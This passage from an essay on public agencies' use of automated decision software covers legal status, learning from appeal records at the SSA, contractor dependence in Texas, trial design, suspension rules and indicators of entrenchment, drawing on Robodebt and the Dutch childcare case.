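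Talbert would treat software as a possible rule if officials must use it, if it limits the reasoning open to them, and if its output becomes part of the record that courts see. The agency would have to disclose how the program steers decisions and, before any major change, consider whether the law requires public notice and comment. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks American law is unclear on whether software that binds officials is guidance, which the agency can change freely, or a legislative rule, which it can change only after consulting the public.

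Requiring consultation for every change would delay repairs as well as hidden cuts. The agency could instead publish every change on the day it takes effect and consult beforehand only on those that remove an option or make refusals more likely. It could then correct the early-payday rule at once if it has legal authority to change the rule, access to the code, and a set of old cases to test whether the new version breaks anything else. An agency that lacks any of these may wait months to make even a correction that is quick to write.

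### Learning from the records

The structured forms that worry Talbert can also help an agency find its mistakes. At the SSA's Appeals Council, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, staff once wrote their analysis as free text on many different forms. The Council's members then mapped agency policy into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision and built it into a program like eCAT. According to Glaze and colleagues, this produced data on why the courts or the Council sent cases back for another decision.

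Staff turned the data into colour-coded tables that showed which errors were common in which offices. They then examined how particular judges had handled the evidence. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. People had developed shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result but sometimes didn't. The office responded with training and, where its own policy was unclear, rewrote the guidance in its manual, making hundreds of changes.

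The agency later added Insight, a program that checks draft decisions for about 30 possible problems, such as citing an age rule that doesn't fit the claimant's date of birth. It doesn't decide anything or recommend a remedy. A lawyer at the agency with an interest in computer science thought of the program. Some staff tried it voluntarily in early 2017, and the agency extended it after finding that it didn't slow them down and that most of those surveyed said its alerts were accurate.

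This is good evidence that an agency can use its own records to change how it works, but weaker evidence that claimants got correct decisions sooner. Two of the four people who wrote the account had led the work they describe, and they acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy were limited. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants waited more than a year for an appeal, and nearly 110,000 died before receiving a final decision.

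Haim thinks internal quality checks like these have often improved decisions more than lawsuits have, because courts see a few individual cases and an agency can see all of them. That seems right when managers want to find errors, but Robodebt's managers had the records and didn't want to find errors in them. Even willing managers can learn only what the form records, so it should include a box for unlisted reasons, and someone should read the answers.

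### Depending on a contractor

In December 2022 Robert Austin, a homeless father in El Paso, Texas, was sleeping in his car with his young daughter. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and Medicaid for her. They qualified, according to The Contrarian, but the state's eligibility system, built by the consultancy Deloitte, rejected their applications. He phoned repeatedly but couldn't reach anyone who could explain why. Legal-aid lawyers later found that the system had wrongly refused thousands of people.

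This account comes from an opinion essay that doesn't describe the state's contract with Deloitte. Texas may have had the right to change the software but no staff who understood it, or it may have had capable staff but a contract that allowed only the supplier to change it. Hiring engineers would help only in the first case. According to the essay, the logic of such systems is usually a trade secret, which can also stop a claimant's lawyers from finding the fault.

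Governments often become dependent on suppliers through ordinary purchasing habits. An official told Nouws and colleagues that Dutch public bodies outsource whatever they can, partly to avoid disrupting markets. Each contract may be sensible, but after several, an agency can lose the ability to judge whether a supplier's explanation or price for a repair is reasonable.

The agency should negotiate before signing, while it can still choose another supplier. It needs the right to inspect and change the rules, to show them to courts, and to take its complete decision records elsewhere in a usable format. The contract should also set a deadline for urgent corrections and make the supplier pay for fixing its mistakes. If the system uses a commercial language model, the agency won't get the model, but it can insist on notice before an update and enough time to run its old cases through the new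 version.

### Starting in a way that allows stopping

Before the software decides anything, the agency can run it alongside officials and compare the results. The trial has to be large enough to include rare problems. If early paydays cause one wrong refusal in 200 claims, a trial of 100 claims has a 61% chance of missing them (0.995 to the power of 100), while a trial of 600 has a 5% chance. The trial also has to run at the time of year when the problem occurs. If employers pay early mainly before Christmas, even a large trial in April could miss it.

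The agency should publish the system's rules before launch, including any cut-off scores and options that the software hides from officials. If the system uses a language model, the agency should also publish the model's version and instructions. It may need to keep secret some of the signs it uses to detect fraud, but then an outside auditor should see them.

Managers find it easier to agree on when to suspend a system before they depend on it. Suppose an agency expects 2% of its automatic refusals to be wrong and re-examines a random 400 every month, whether or not anyone appealed them. It might suspend automatic refusals if 16 or more of the 400 are wrong. If the true rate stays at 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate rises to 6%, the agency has about a 97% chance of noticing in the first month. A fault that affects only a small group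 could still go unnoticed, so the agency should sample some groups more heavily.

To keep its staff skilled, the agency can have officials decide a small random share of ordinary claims from start to finish. In the office with 10,000 claims a week, 2% would be 200 claims, or the work of four officials. The agency could also use their decisions to keep checking how the software's compare. The people in those 200 cases might wait longer, so they should go to the front of the officials' queue.

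The system's authority should expire, perhaps after three years, unless a senior official renews it on published evidence. The agency can't realistically let that authority expire if it can't cope without the software, so the review should start at least a year earlier and include a costed plan for replacing the software or returning to human decisions. Renewal could easily become a formality, so there is reason to have an outside body check the evidence.

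### Signs that a system has become entrenched

An agency can watch four figures from the day it launches.

| Measure | How to count it | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correction time | From the wrong decision to the money or service arriving | The slowest tenth of cases keep getting slower |
| Rule-change time | From confirming a fault to applying a corrected rule | Staff know about faults for months |
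| Repeated errors | New cases with a fault that someone has already proved on appeal | The number doesn't fall after a successful appeal |
| Access to a person who can act | Share of cases with a reported problem that reach someone able to change the result | Most end with someone who can only explain |

All four would have looked very poor in the Dutch case. Parents could complain only to a call centre, and local social services had no power to help. When parents won in the lower courts, the tax administration appealed and kept the rule. Many parents are still waiting for full compensation seven years after the highest court reversed its position.

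Managers can make these figures look better than they are. If the agency measures the time taken to change a rule from the date it confirms a fault, delaying confirmation shortens the measured time. Robodebt's officials avoided confirming a fault by leaving their lawyers' draft advice unfinished. The agency should therefore also record when someone first reported the fault, let an outside body decide which reports were credible, and publish the number of faults still waiting for a decision.
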